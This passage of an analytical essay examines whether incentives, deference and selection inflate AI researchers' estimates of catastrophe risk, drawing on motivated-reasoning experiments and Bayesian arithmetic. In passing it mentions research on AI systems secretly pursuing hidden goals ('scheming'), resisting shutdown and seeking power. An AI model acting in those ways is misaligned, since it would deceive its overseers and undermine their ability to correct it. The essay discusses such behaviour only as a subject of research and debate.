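The difference matters when the evidence changes. Suppose one of her arguments fails and the rest support only 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If admiration always adds 20 points, she will now say 25%. If it multiplies her odds by 3.9, they become about 1 to 5, and she will say 17%. If she has become known for the figure of 30% and doesn't want to give it up, she will keep saying 30%. An observer who saw her estimate fall from 30% to 17% might conclude that she was following the evidence. She partly would be, but her estimate would still be more than three times what the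 evidence supports.

### What an observer can look for

The reasons a researcher gives for a belief are weak evidence of what it rests on. Gibbs describes an experiment reported by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who gave people a story about incest designed so that no harm could come of it. Many said firmly that the incest was wrong and cited the harm that incest often does. When the experimenter reminded them that none of this applied to the story, they gave other reasons or none, but didn't change their minds. Similarly, if a researcher answers every refutation with a new argument but keeps the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe, her estimate probably doesn't rest on the arguments she gives.

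A more telling sign is whether a researcher's estimate of the danger falls when one of her supporting arguments fails. Someone with several good arguments can lose one and reasonably still think the danger is serious, but her estimate should usually fall. For example, a researcher might start at odds of 1 to 19 and have three independent arguments that each double her odds, bringing her to 8 to 19, or about 30%. If one of them fails, she should go to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If she stays at 30%, she may have found new evidence in the meantime, or she may never have relied on that argument. Otherwise, something other than argument is probably keeping her estimate high.

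It helps if a researcher says beforehand how much each argument matters to her, because once an argument has failed, it is easy to decide that it was never important. She might write down that she would halve her estimate of the risk of catastrophe if a certain kind of experiment came out well. If it does and she doesn't halve her estimate, she should explain why.

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind is a real example, though he began as a sceptic. By his account, he gave up his scepticism when he did not find the good counterarguments he had assumed experts had. If that account is accurate, his scepticism rested largely on that assumption. The same test can be applied to people who now say that AI is safe.

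Another test is what happens when a reward disappears. If people who leave the field for unrelated jobs keep their estimates of the danger for years afterwards, the job wasn't sustaining them. If their estimates fall, the evidence is harder to interpret, because people who have started to doubt the danger are more likely to leave. It would help to know what they thought in the months before they left, and why they left. Somebody who moved abroad because of a sick parent provides better evidence than somebody who resigned after an argument about the risks.

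A researcher who changes her estimate when an argument fails may be responding to the argument or following other people's opinions. If a well-known argument collapses and the whole field drops from 30% to 20%, a researcher who cares only about fitting in will lower her estimate too, and her record will look the same as a careful colleague's. The order in which people changed their estimates can help to tell the two apart. A researcher who lowered hers while her friends were still defending the argument had something to lose, and was probably responding to the argument itself.

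## Whether rewards that arrive after a belief can still distort it

Nobody can observe how a researcher would have judged the arguments about AI if she had met them with nothing to gain. In a laboratory, though, experimenters decide who gets a reward and when people learn about it, so they can compare people who judged the evidence before learning of the reward with people who judged it afterwards. This comparison is useful for thinking about the founders, who first judged the arguments before the large grants arrived and have been judging new ones since.

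### A commission, before or after

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had volunteers act as financial advisers. Each adviser recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a $1 commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only afterwards. The researchers also varied how good an excuse advisers had for preferring the investment that paid the commission. The table gives the share of advisers who recommended that investment.

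| Excuse for recommending the paid investment | Learned of the commission before judging | Learned of it after judging |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Over 60% | 33% |
| Weaker | 53% | 25% |
| None | About 30% | About 30% |

This fits Kunda's point that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it. An adviser who knows about the commission while she compares the investments can give extra weight to anything that favours the one she is paid to recommend. An adviser who hears about it later already has an opinion, and may have to go against it to earn the dollar. When advisers had no excuse for preferring the paid investment, knowing early didn't help them justify it, so the timing made no difference. Roughly three in ten recommended it anyway, and most of them presumably knew they were doing it for the money.

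The first row also allows a rough estimate of how many people the early knowledge swayed. Out of 100 advisers who heard late, 33 recommended the paid investment and 67 didn't. If all 100 had heard early, at least 60 would have recommended it. Assuming that hearing early put nobody off, it would have changed the advice of at least

(60 − 33) ÷ 67 ≈ 40%

of the people who would otherwise have passed up the dollar.

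People can give advice they don't believe. But the two groups of advisers also differed by about 34 percentage points in what they said the client would prefer, according to the list of earlier experimental results in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021). The advisers weren't paid to answer that question accurately, so some may have been defending the advice they gave.

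An adviser who learns of a reward only after seeing the evidence resembles a founder, who judged the case for worrying before there was much money in it. But the adviser gets no more evidence after that, while the founder keeps getting more.

In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) studied how people respond to new evidence when they have a stake in it. Across their experiments, 9,323 people played advisers who recommended product A or product B to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2, so it was worth $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be good or bad, with an 80% chance of paying $2 if it was good and a 40% chance if it was bad. Each adviser saw one random draw from product B and earned a 15-cent commission for recommending one particular product.

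A draw of $2 should raise the probability that B is good from 50% to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%,

which makes B worth about $1.33. A draw of $0 should lower it to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%,

which makes B worth $1.00. So an honest adviser recommends B after a good draw and A after a bad one. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found that advisers' beliefs stayed closer to 50% when the draw went against their commission than when it agreed with it. Advisers who saw the draw before they learned which product paid them gave better advice when the two conflicted. When there was no conflict, the order didn't matter.

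These people had no history with either product, yet they discounted bad news for 15 cents. A founder may have judged the first arguments fairly, but when he reads a reassuring paper today, he is like an adviser who already knows her commission when she sees the draw.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also let advisers choose whether to see the draw or their commission first. About 30% were willing to pay to see the draw first, and about 41% to see the commission first. The experimenters granted each choice only three times in four, so that they could compare advisers who got their wish with those who didn't. Where the draw and the commission conflicted, advisers who asked for the commission first and got it recommended the paid product 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who asked for the draw first and got it. There was no such gap among advisers who didn't get their wish, so the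 order mattered, not just the advisers' characters.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that experts may similarly choose employers based on how well an organisation guards against bias. If they are right, the claims about selection and distortion are harder to separate in practice, because some people choose the conditions that will distort their judgment.

### Two sides of a lawsuit

A person can also acquire a stake by being assigned a side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues paired volunteers as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, with the plaintiff asking for $100,000. Both volunteers read the same 27 pages of evidence, then guessed what a judge who had read those pages awarded, with a reward for getting close, and said what settlement they thought was fair. Some learned their side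 before reading the evidence, and others only afterwards.

Plaintiffs and defendants who knew their side before reading disagreed more about the fair settlement and the judge's award, and fewer of these pairs settled. Schwardmann and colleagues report that knowing early widened the disagreement by 1.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary) for the fair settlement and 0.93 for the judge's award. These are very large effects for a psychology experiment.

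Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found effects about half as big, at 0.65 and 0.39. Knowing one's side early still made settlement less likely, but by much less than before. Their Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect, rather than to an effect like the original one. They attribute this to the smaller size of the effect and consider the replication successful, which seems a little generous. The effect went in the same direction both times, but anyone who quotes only the 1995 figures is probably exaggerating it.

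Hippel and Hoeppner found that the lower settlement rate came entirely from people weighing the legal arguments in their own favour. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) likewise trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively. So the volunteers who knew their side early seem to have read the same 27 pages differently.

Reading more may not correct a self-serving belief. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had volunteers negotiate a simulated labour dispute, and found that background information about the dispute made each side's idea of a fair outcome more self-serving. Bargaining with the other side afterwards reduced the bias. The literature on AI risk is enormous, and much of it supports more than one conclusion. An employee who spends years on it will know far more than an outsider, but if she began with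 a stake in the answer, she will also have more material to support the answer that suits her.

The bias is sometimes easy to reduce. In a later experiment with the same lawsuit, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), half of 98 business students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Without the list, plaintiffs' average prediction of the judge's award was $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. In the team's earlier work, telling participants about the bias had not reduced it. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Many people on both sides talk about AI researchers' motives in the same way.

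Business students have little experience of lawsuits, but professionals seem to have the same tendency. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 law students to a side in a simulated injury case, and they note that earlier research found the same tendency in practising lawyers.

### Working for someone

Companies hire auditors to be neutral. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the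 cases were hypothetical, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction but not by a statistically significant amount.

Moore and colleagues then ran an experiment with real payments. Volunteers played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent who advised one of them. After giving their advice, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents said $9.8 million.

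Some agents got a flat $9, some got more if their side struck a better deal, and some could hope for further business from their client. The kind of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, though with only 56 agents spread over six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, agents on a flat fee favoured their side even though they gained nothing by doing so.

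The results for agents on flat fees suggest that paying a researcher the same salary whatever she concludes isn't enough to keep her judgment neutral. Working for someone who plainly prefers one answer may be enough to bias it, and people tend not to notice by how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

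This applies to staff at AI companies as much as to staff at nonprofits. In a third experiment, Moore and colleagues let some agents spend a few minutes getting to know their clients, to test whether friendship made the bias worse. The conversations made no significant difference, but a few minutes of talking is a poor substitute for ten years of sharing offices and going to each other's weddings.

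### Arguing for something

Many researchers on AI risk spend part of their time persuading others, through talks, grant applications and newspaper articles. Schwardmann and colleagues tested how arguing for a position affects the person arguing, using 473 competitive debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assign each debater to argue for or against a motion, for example that the EU was wrong to introduce freedom of movement. Debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain relevant factual claims were to be true, and which side was likely to win the same debate in other rooms.

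At the start of the tournament, before anybody had a side, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated a fact about 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true if it helped their side. They also thought their own side was about 5.9 points more likely to win in the other rooms. Their side had no clear effect on which charities they gave money to. The effects on the two kinds of belief were about a quarter of a standard deviation. With the charities included, the average effect was about a fifth of the typical laboratory effect.

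Debating didn't bring the two sides back together. Each debater heard an hour of arguments, including the best the other side could find, and could list more arguments afterward. But the gap in factual beliefs was still 5.1 points, and at the online tournaments, where the researchers repeated the question about winning, the gap in confidence was 7.9 points.

On the second day of the online tournaments, the researchers repeated the questions that debaters had answered before being randomly assigned a side. The gap between the two sides' answers was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates. This is the most direct evidence here that a stake acquired after a belief can change it, because the debaters first gave an opinion with no stake in it, then gave different answers the day after they were assigned a side.

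The researchers also tried paying for accuracy. At the online tournaments, some questions carried a prize of €5 and others €50. The larger prize didn't reduce the bias in factual beliefs. It seemed to reduce the bias in confidence by about 4 points, but this could easily have been due to chance.

These payments were a weaker test than they sound. Debaters didn't win or lose €50 according to whether they were right. A more accurate answer only gave them a slightly better chance of winning. The neutral judges, who answered the same questions, had a 69.3% chance of winning each prize, against 65.3% for debaters playing for €50. The bias therefore cost a debater about

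€50 × (0.693 − 0.653) = €2

per question. Someone who is trying to win a debate may not go to much trouble for €2, even if she could. A researcher who overstates the probability of AI catastrophe loses even less, because nobody can score her answer for years or possibly ever.

More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. The judges predicted the bias fairly well. So people in the debating world know that arguing for a side changes what a debater thinks, but it still happens to them.

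### Beliefs that last without a reward

A belief can also survive without either a reward or good evidence. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when people hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was wrong, or after strong evidence has come in against it. Suppose a student reads a paper claiming that AI models trained in a certain way always try to avoid being switched off, and she works out an explanation that makes sense to her. A year later the researchers withdraw the paper because of a programming error. Her explanation still sounds just as convincing to her, so she may go on believing the claim without the evidence that led her to it.

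An exercise like the one that helped the litigants can help here. Babcock and colleagues mention experiments by the psychologist Anderson in which people clung less to their beliefs after working out how the opposite could be true.

Belief perseverance makes the maintenance claim harder to prove. If a founder keeps the same estimate after his original argument has failed, a critic may blame his salary, but he might have kept it even if he had always worked in an unrelated job. The same goes for a sceptic who hasn't changed her mind since 2005. Ng's account of growing alarm involves a different obstacle to changing one's mind, the wish to appear consistent to other people, whereas the student may never have told anybody what she thinks.

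Perseverance can explain why an estimate doesn't fall when it should. It can't easily explain why one rises.

### Small sums and short experiments

None of the people in these experiments was an AI researcher, and the stakes were tiny. The experiments don't support a simple rule that larger rewards cause more bias, so we can't assume that a career biases judgment enormously because 15 cents can bias it. The kind of pay made no clear difference to the agents who valued the company. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found that the share of advisers who asked to see their commission first fell to 13% when there was less to gain from distorting their beliefs, but didn't rise comparably when the gains were raised above the usual level.

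The experiments were also short. The longest lasted two days, while some founders have worked on AI risk for more than twenty years. A small bias could grow over that time, or repeated criticism from colleagues and opponents could reduce it. Hearing the other side for an hour did little to correct the debaters, but they were trying to win at the time.

Schwardmann and colleagues describe some evidence from outside the laboratory. Di Tella and colleagues studied squatters, some of whom gained legal ownership of their land more or less by chance, and found that the new owners came to hold more favourable views of markets than the others. This reward was large, and it reached people who had presumably formed opinions about the economy long before. But owning land might also teach someone how markets work, so the new owners may not have been reasoning badly. Schwardmann and colleagues also cite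 research in which financial advisers put their own money into the underperforming funds that they earned commissions for selling. The advisers seem to have believed their own sales pitch, although people who already liked those funds may have been more willing to sell them.

The size of the laboratory effects is also uncertain, since they were much smaller among the debaters and in the replication of the lawsuit experiment. Schwardmann and colleagues think publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results, may have made the earlier effects look larger than they are. They also found that the effect varied a lot from one motion to another, so nobody can correct a researcher's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by subtracting the 7 points measured in a debate about freedom of movement.

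Most of the experiments also gave each person a stake in one known answer, whereas the pressures on AI researchers often conflict.

### Evidence that came after the money

In the experiments, people who judged evidence before they learned what they stood to gain were less biased about it. So money probably didn't distort how the founders read the first arguments, although the hope of approval might have. But they have judged all later evidence knowing what their salaries, reputations and friendships depend on. Much of the evidence came later, since the chatbots and AI agents that researchers now test didn't exist in 2015.

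Suppose a founder's estimate in 2014 was 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that this was what the evidence supported. Since then he has read eight important results. Four were worrying and should each double his odds, and four were reassuring and should each halve them. An impartial reader would still be at 10%. The founder doubles his odds for each worrying result, but he finds reasons to doubt the reassuring ones and divides by only 1.6. Each pair of results then multiplies his odds by 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25, and after four pairs they have grown by a factor of

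1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4.

His odds are now 2.4 to 9, or about 21%, so his estimate has doubled although the evidence was evenly balanced. An investor in AI companies who also started at 10% has the opposite bias. She halves her odds for each reassuring result and multiplies them by only 1.6 for each worrying one, so she ends up at about 4%. They agreed in 2014 and have read the same eight results since, and both could truthfully say they formed their views before they had any money at stake.

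The size of the bias in this example is invented. It could be much smaller among people who expect hostile experts to check their reasoning, and some founders may have no bias at all. But a founder can't rule it out by pointing to what he wrote in 2003, because that is evidence about how he read the arguments available then.

Many later entrants already had something at stake when they first judged the arguments. The imaginary researcher B did his first serious reading on AI while working for a nonprofit. If his employer or colleagues preferred one answer, he is like the advisers who knew about their commission before they looked at the investments.

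Whether someone formed the belief before learning of the rewards matters more than the year in which they formed it. A student who read Bostrom's book in 2016 and made up her mind before she had heard of any jobs in the field first met the arguments in much the same position as the founders, although she counts as a later entrant. If she wrote down an estimate of the risk at the time, she can compare it with her current one and review the results she has dismissed since she was hired.

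## What the founders' early views show about people who joined after 2015

The founders' early statements are evidence about the founders, but most of the people who now estimate the risk of AI catastrophe joined the field later. Defenders of the field usually want the early statements to count in favour of these later arrivals too. We can judge how much they should count with Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability, by comparing how likely the statements would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely they would be if it were false. The probabilities in the next few paragraphs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

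Start with the hypothesis that money is the only reason anyone believes AI is dangerous, and give it a probability of 50%. If it were true, we would hardly expect to find founders who held the belief before the money arrived. We might still find a few who had secretly hoped for money, so let the probability of finding them be 0.05. If the hypothesis were false, we would expect to find unpaid believers, so let the probability be 0.95. Once we learn about the founders, the probability that money is the only reason becomes

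(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 5%.

Now take the hypothesis that incentives have inflated the estimates of people who joined after 2015. If this were true, it would hardly be surprising that some people worried decades earlier without pay. Ng's account of escalation even begins with people who are already mildly worried. The founders' early belief might be a little less likely, because incentives have more room to work when the arguments are weak, and weak arguments would have convinced fewer founders. So let its probability be 0.90 if later estimates are inflated and 0.95 if they aren't. Starting from 50% again, the probability of inflation becomes

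(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%.

The founders' early views nearly refute the hypothesis that incentives created AI researchers' fear of catastrophe, because it is a claim about everyone, and even a few people who held the fear without being paid for it count heavily against it. Their views barely affect the hypothesis that incentives now keep the fear going. However many early believers were unpaid, incentives could still lead people who joined later to put the risk at, for example, 20% when their evidence supports 10%.

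A defender could reject the 0.90. But to lower the probability that later estimates are inflated to 20%, they would have to assume that, if those estimates are inflated, there was only about a 0.24 chance that the founders would have held their early belief. It is hard to see why the chance would be that low, since a bias that affects somebody hired in 2020 could not have stopped Yudkowsky from worrying in 2003.

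The founders' early views would be stronger evidence about later entrants if the two groups' beliefs were connected. Later entrants might have trusted the founders about the danger, worked through the same arguments themselves, or entered the field because the founders picked them.

### Taking the founders' word

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about when very capable AI will arrive. It asked them to name the three people or sources they deferred to most. The most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own judgment, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next.

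The survey probably understates how much people defer. Anyone could respond, and people with their own views may have been more eager to. One reader suggested that people like to say they have worked something out for themselves. Another said that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts had largely shaped her view even when she thought it was her own. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers model sentences for people in this position, including "I honestly don't know who to defer to".

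These answers are about dates, and people may defer more or less about the probability of catastrophe. But if they defer in the same way, the founders' early sincerity matters less than it seems. The outsider respondents trusted most worked at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and Yudkowsky was only one of several people in the second group.

Somebody who defers can hold an accurate estimate, in the way that a patient can be right about her illness because her doctor is. But her opinion adds little to the doctor's. Statisticians can work out how little. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely they spread), and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then

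σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the group is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two. The table gives the result for other groups.

| Number of people | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
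| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the views of 1,000 people is hardly more accurate than averaging those of 100. Such a correlation can arise if half of the variance comes from a mistake that everyone shares, perhaps one they took from the same founder, and half from each person's own mistakes. Averaging removes only the individual mistakes.

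Nobody has measured the correlation among AI risk researchers, so 0.5 is a guess. Their estimates do seem to cluster. A reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people, noted that those from MIRI gave much higher estimates than the others. The MIRI respondents may have learned their numbers from Yudkowsky, or gone to work for him because they already agreed.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks deference to Yudkowsky has a large influence. In reflections on his 2022 post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he cites the reaction to "Death with Dignity", an essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to survive AI. Because the essay had no significant new arguments, Garfinkel attributes its effect largely to who wrote it.

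Garfinkel adds that being early isn't always a sign of good judgment. Someone may be the first to believe a theory because he is overconfident, and he may then become attached to it. People who came to accept the idea after dismissing it, as Karnofsky did, have at least shown that they can change their minds. In his late teens and early twenties, Yudkowsky decided that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel concedes that he cherry-picked his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes. But if he is right that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, then an estimate of the risk can be too high without any financial incentive, and people who trust Yudkowsky will sincerely repeat the error.

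A commenter on the post strongly disagreed. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and thought anybody who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He also found it compelling that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. But the community would have done that if Yudkowsky was right or if many of its members simply trusted him.

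The same commenter argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less useful for estimating probabilities. Garfinkel replied that the community had already agreed to take the danger seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%. If both are right, trusting the founders is a reasonable way to decide that AI catastrophe deserves serious work, but a poor way to estimate how likely it is.

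Some people try to keep their estimates independent of other people's. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a forum post about when advanced AI will arrive, one person says he usually states probabilities close to what he would say without deferring to anyone, "to avoid deference cascades". He adds that he can't fully separate his own views from other people's, because his come from talking to so many people.

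### Working through the arguments

If people who joined later examined the arguments for themselves, their agreement would be much stronger evidence for the founders' views. We can partly test whether arguments can persuade people who gain nothing by agreeing.

In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each (*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, 2022). Most had submitted papers to leading machine learning conferences, and few worked on AI catastrophe. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers' pay for their time didn't depend on what they thought of the arguments.

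Of the 97 people interviewed, 55 called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new in their work.

This is good evidence that an hour of argument can affect people whose jobs and friendships don't depend on what they conclude. But the follow-up was a yes-or-no question, "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", so the answers don't show which way beliefs moved, or how far. There was no comparison group, and some people may have said yes to be polite to a friendly interviewer. Usually fewer than 5% of the conference researchers invited replied, so those who took part were probably more open to conversation than most.

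Gates found that people who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49. Neither their sympathy for the arguments nor their timelines predicted a lasting effect. If the interviews had only encouraged people who already agreed, sympathy should have predicted one.

The arguments didn't usually lead the people they affected to join the field. None of those who did something new at work had told Gates that they would be interested in working on alignment. Of the 55 people who answered a question about this, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of these said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or an incentive. So an argument may change a researcher's beliefs without any reward, while the reward determines whether we ever hear her estimates.

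Some people who joined later have described being persuaded in this way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, recalls that he was sceptical about AI progress until the pandemic, when he saw the empirical case that a revolution was imminent and abruptly changed his mind. He then took a job at OpenAI to think about what his field could do for AI safety. Others ridiculed him for taking language models seriously, so he had some reason not to change his mind. In 2023 he put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, which suggests that a person can work on the problem without a high estimate of the risk.

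Later entrants have also criticised the arguments from inside the field. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel went through Bostrom's case and discussed what changes if AI improves smoothly. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) sets out the standard argument and lists the gaps Grace saw in it. The argument, which she took from many conversations in the AI risk community, begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. People who only wanted to keep their friends' approval would have had little reason to make these criticisms.

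Evidence about people who joined after 2015 comes from what they have done. We can learn whether newcomers have examined the arguments by asking which of the gaps Grace found in them they think they can fill, and it makes no difference whether Bostrom wrote his first paper on the subject in 2001 or 2021.

### Getting in by agreement

The founders, and people close to them, also influence who gets into the field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with helping them decide to join. To join the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, people must earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators say working on alignment for a living isn't enough. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, told Transformer it was much easier to take on someone he already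 knew.

If the founders admitted only people who agreed with them, everyone in the field would agree whether the founders' arguments were good or bad, so outsiders could learn nothing from the agreement. The real field isn't that selective, since it includes Grace and Garfinkel. But a milder preference for agreement would still make later entrants' views look more like independent confirmation than they are.

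An article in Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), raises the concern that people in such a small world may mistake groupthink for truth. It describes a paper on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. The paper compares this research with attempts to teach apes language about fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. It accepts that most people who study AI safety are sincerely concerned about the effects of powerful AI, but suggests that this concern may make them too quick to see rogue behaviour. If so, an honest belief can distort later judgments even without a financial incentive.

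Newcomers often encounter arguments about AI's dangers and jobs in the field at the same time. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation from the effective altruism movement, published an interview with Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on machine learning long before he turned to AI's dangers. Bengio argues that companies' current training methods inevitably give AI systems hidden goals. The same page points readers to open jobs at LawZero, where he is scientific director, and at Coefficient Giving.

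### The same arguments, with more evidence

The best case for treating the founders' views as relevant is that people who joined later are answering the same question with more information. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the influential arguments for catastrophe. One, which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, is that under certain assumptions advanced AI systems will probably seek power in dangerous ways while pursuing their goals. Turing's expectation that machines would take control is an early, related idea, and the argument Gates put to researchers about AI resisting shutdown is part of the Problem of Power-Seeking.

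Unpaid people found this reasoning convincing before 2015, so people who joined later could have found it convincing without pay too. The founders' example weakens the assumption that only a reward could sustain a newcomer's belief. It is also slight evidence about newcomers' estimates of the risk, since estimates from before 2015 already included 5% and 10%.

A defender who thinks the connection is this close could give the founders' early belief a probability of only 0.60 if later estimates are inflated. Starting from 50%, the probability of inflation would then fall to

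(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%.

This reduction is modest, and it wouldn't apply to somebody who puts the risk at 80%, which is far above the usual early figures. The defence of her estimate has to rest on evidence that has appeared since then.

That evidence could justify a large rise, because researchers can now test systems that the founders could only imagine. Critics tend to find it suspicious that estimates have gone up together, but honest estimates can move in a predictable direction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it a misconception that they can't. Consider a researcher at 10% who thinks there is an 80% chance that the next few years will look a bit worrying and take her to 12%, and a 20% chance that a reassuring discovery will take her down to 2%. Her expected future estimate is

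(0.8 × 12%) + (0.2 × 2%) = 10%,

which is exactly where she is now, although she will probably end up higher. In a field full of such people, most estimates would rise without any bias.

But if she thought there was a 60% chance that her estimate would double from 10% to 20%, her expected future estimate would be at least 12%, and she ought to raise it today. So when most people in a field have doubled their estimates, either the evidence has been worse than they expected or something besides evidence has moved them. We can't tell which from the founders' early statements.

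### A different danger

The best case that the founders' early views reveal little about people who joined after 2015 starts with what the founders feared. Tom Adamczewski noted in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that people working on AI gave several quite different reasons for doing so. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had assumed that a superintelligent AI would probably emerge through a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Without that jump, it is harder to see how one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or why people couldn't correct their mistakes by trial and error. Later arguments don't assume a jump, and some don't rely on the alignment problem either.

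| Argument | Needs a sudden jump | Needs alignment to fail | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Existential catastrophe is likely |
| Gradual loss of influence, from Christiano and Grace | No | Yes | Human values slowly stop mattering; not clearly an existential catastrophe |
| Misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values | No | No | Serious harm, rarely on an existential scale |

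Adamczewski thought that people had generally made the newer arguments in less detail, and that it wasn't always clear which argument motivated whom. If a founder feared a sudden jump and a newcomer fears misuse by a dictator, the founder's belief is evidence that the first argument can persuade someone who isn't paid to believe it, but it tells us nothing about the second. Even if both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the founder's estimate wouldn't support the newcomer's.

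Some people see the change as one of emphasis. Once ordinary AI research began to produce impressive systems, people could explain where a dangerous machine might come from without imagining one that redesigned itself overnight. On this reading, the founders were right that AI could become dangerous but wrong about how that would happen. That is possible, and Bengio's argument about hidden goals has a lot in common with the old worry about alignment. But his argument rests on facts about how companies train today's systems, which no founder could have known in 2003.

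The founders' own estimates have also changed. TIME (2023) reports that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, in earnest, that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity", and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. A spokesperson told the magazine that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement savings, because AI will be so disruptive that ordinary retirement planning is pointless. Currier (2025) quotes a New York Times journalist whom Yudkowsky told, when they first met, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

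Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, after the announcement, so the increase can hardly have caused it. But his early worry doesn't support his present estimate of the risk. The arguments that convinced him in the early 2000s left him thinking that a careful team might build superhuman AI safely. He became nearly certain of catastrophe later, when he had a salary and a large following.

Bostrom no longer agrees with Yudkowsky about what to do. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) contrasts the caution of *Superintelligence* with a new working paper, in which he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He calls himself "a fretful optimist" in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Neither the comparison nor the label shows how likely he thinks catastrophe is, since a dying patient may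 accept surgery that has a high chance of killing her.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took up the subject before the large grants arrived, so a newcomer can't use the dates to choose between them. If she sides with Yudkowsky and puts the risk of catastrophe at 95%, or with Bostrom and favours going ahead with AI development, she will need a reason other than their early records.

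## What surveys can and cannot show about later estimates

Surveys can show what many people who took up AI risk after 2015 think now, but a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Selection can raise a field's average even if it is less strict than in the earlier example, where only worried people joined.

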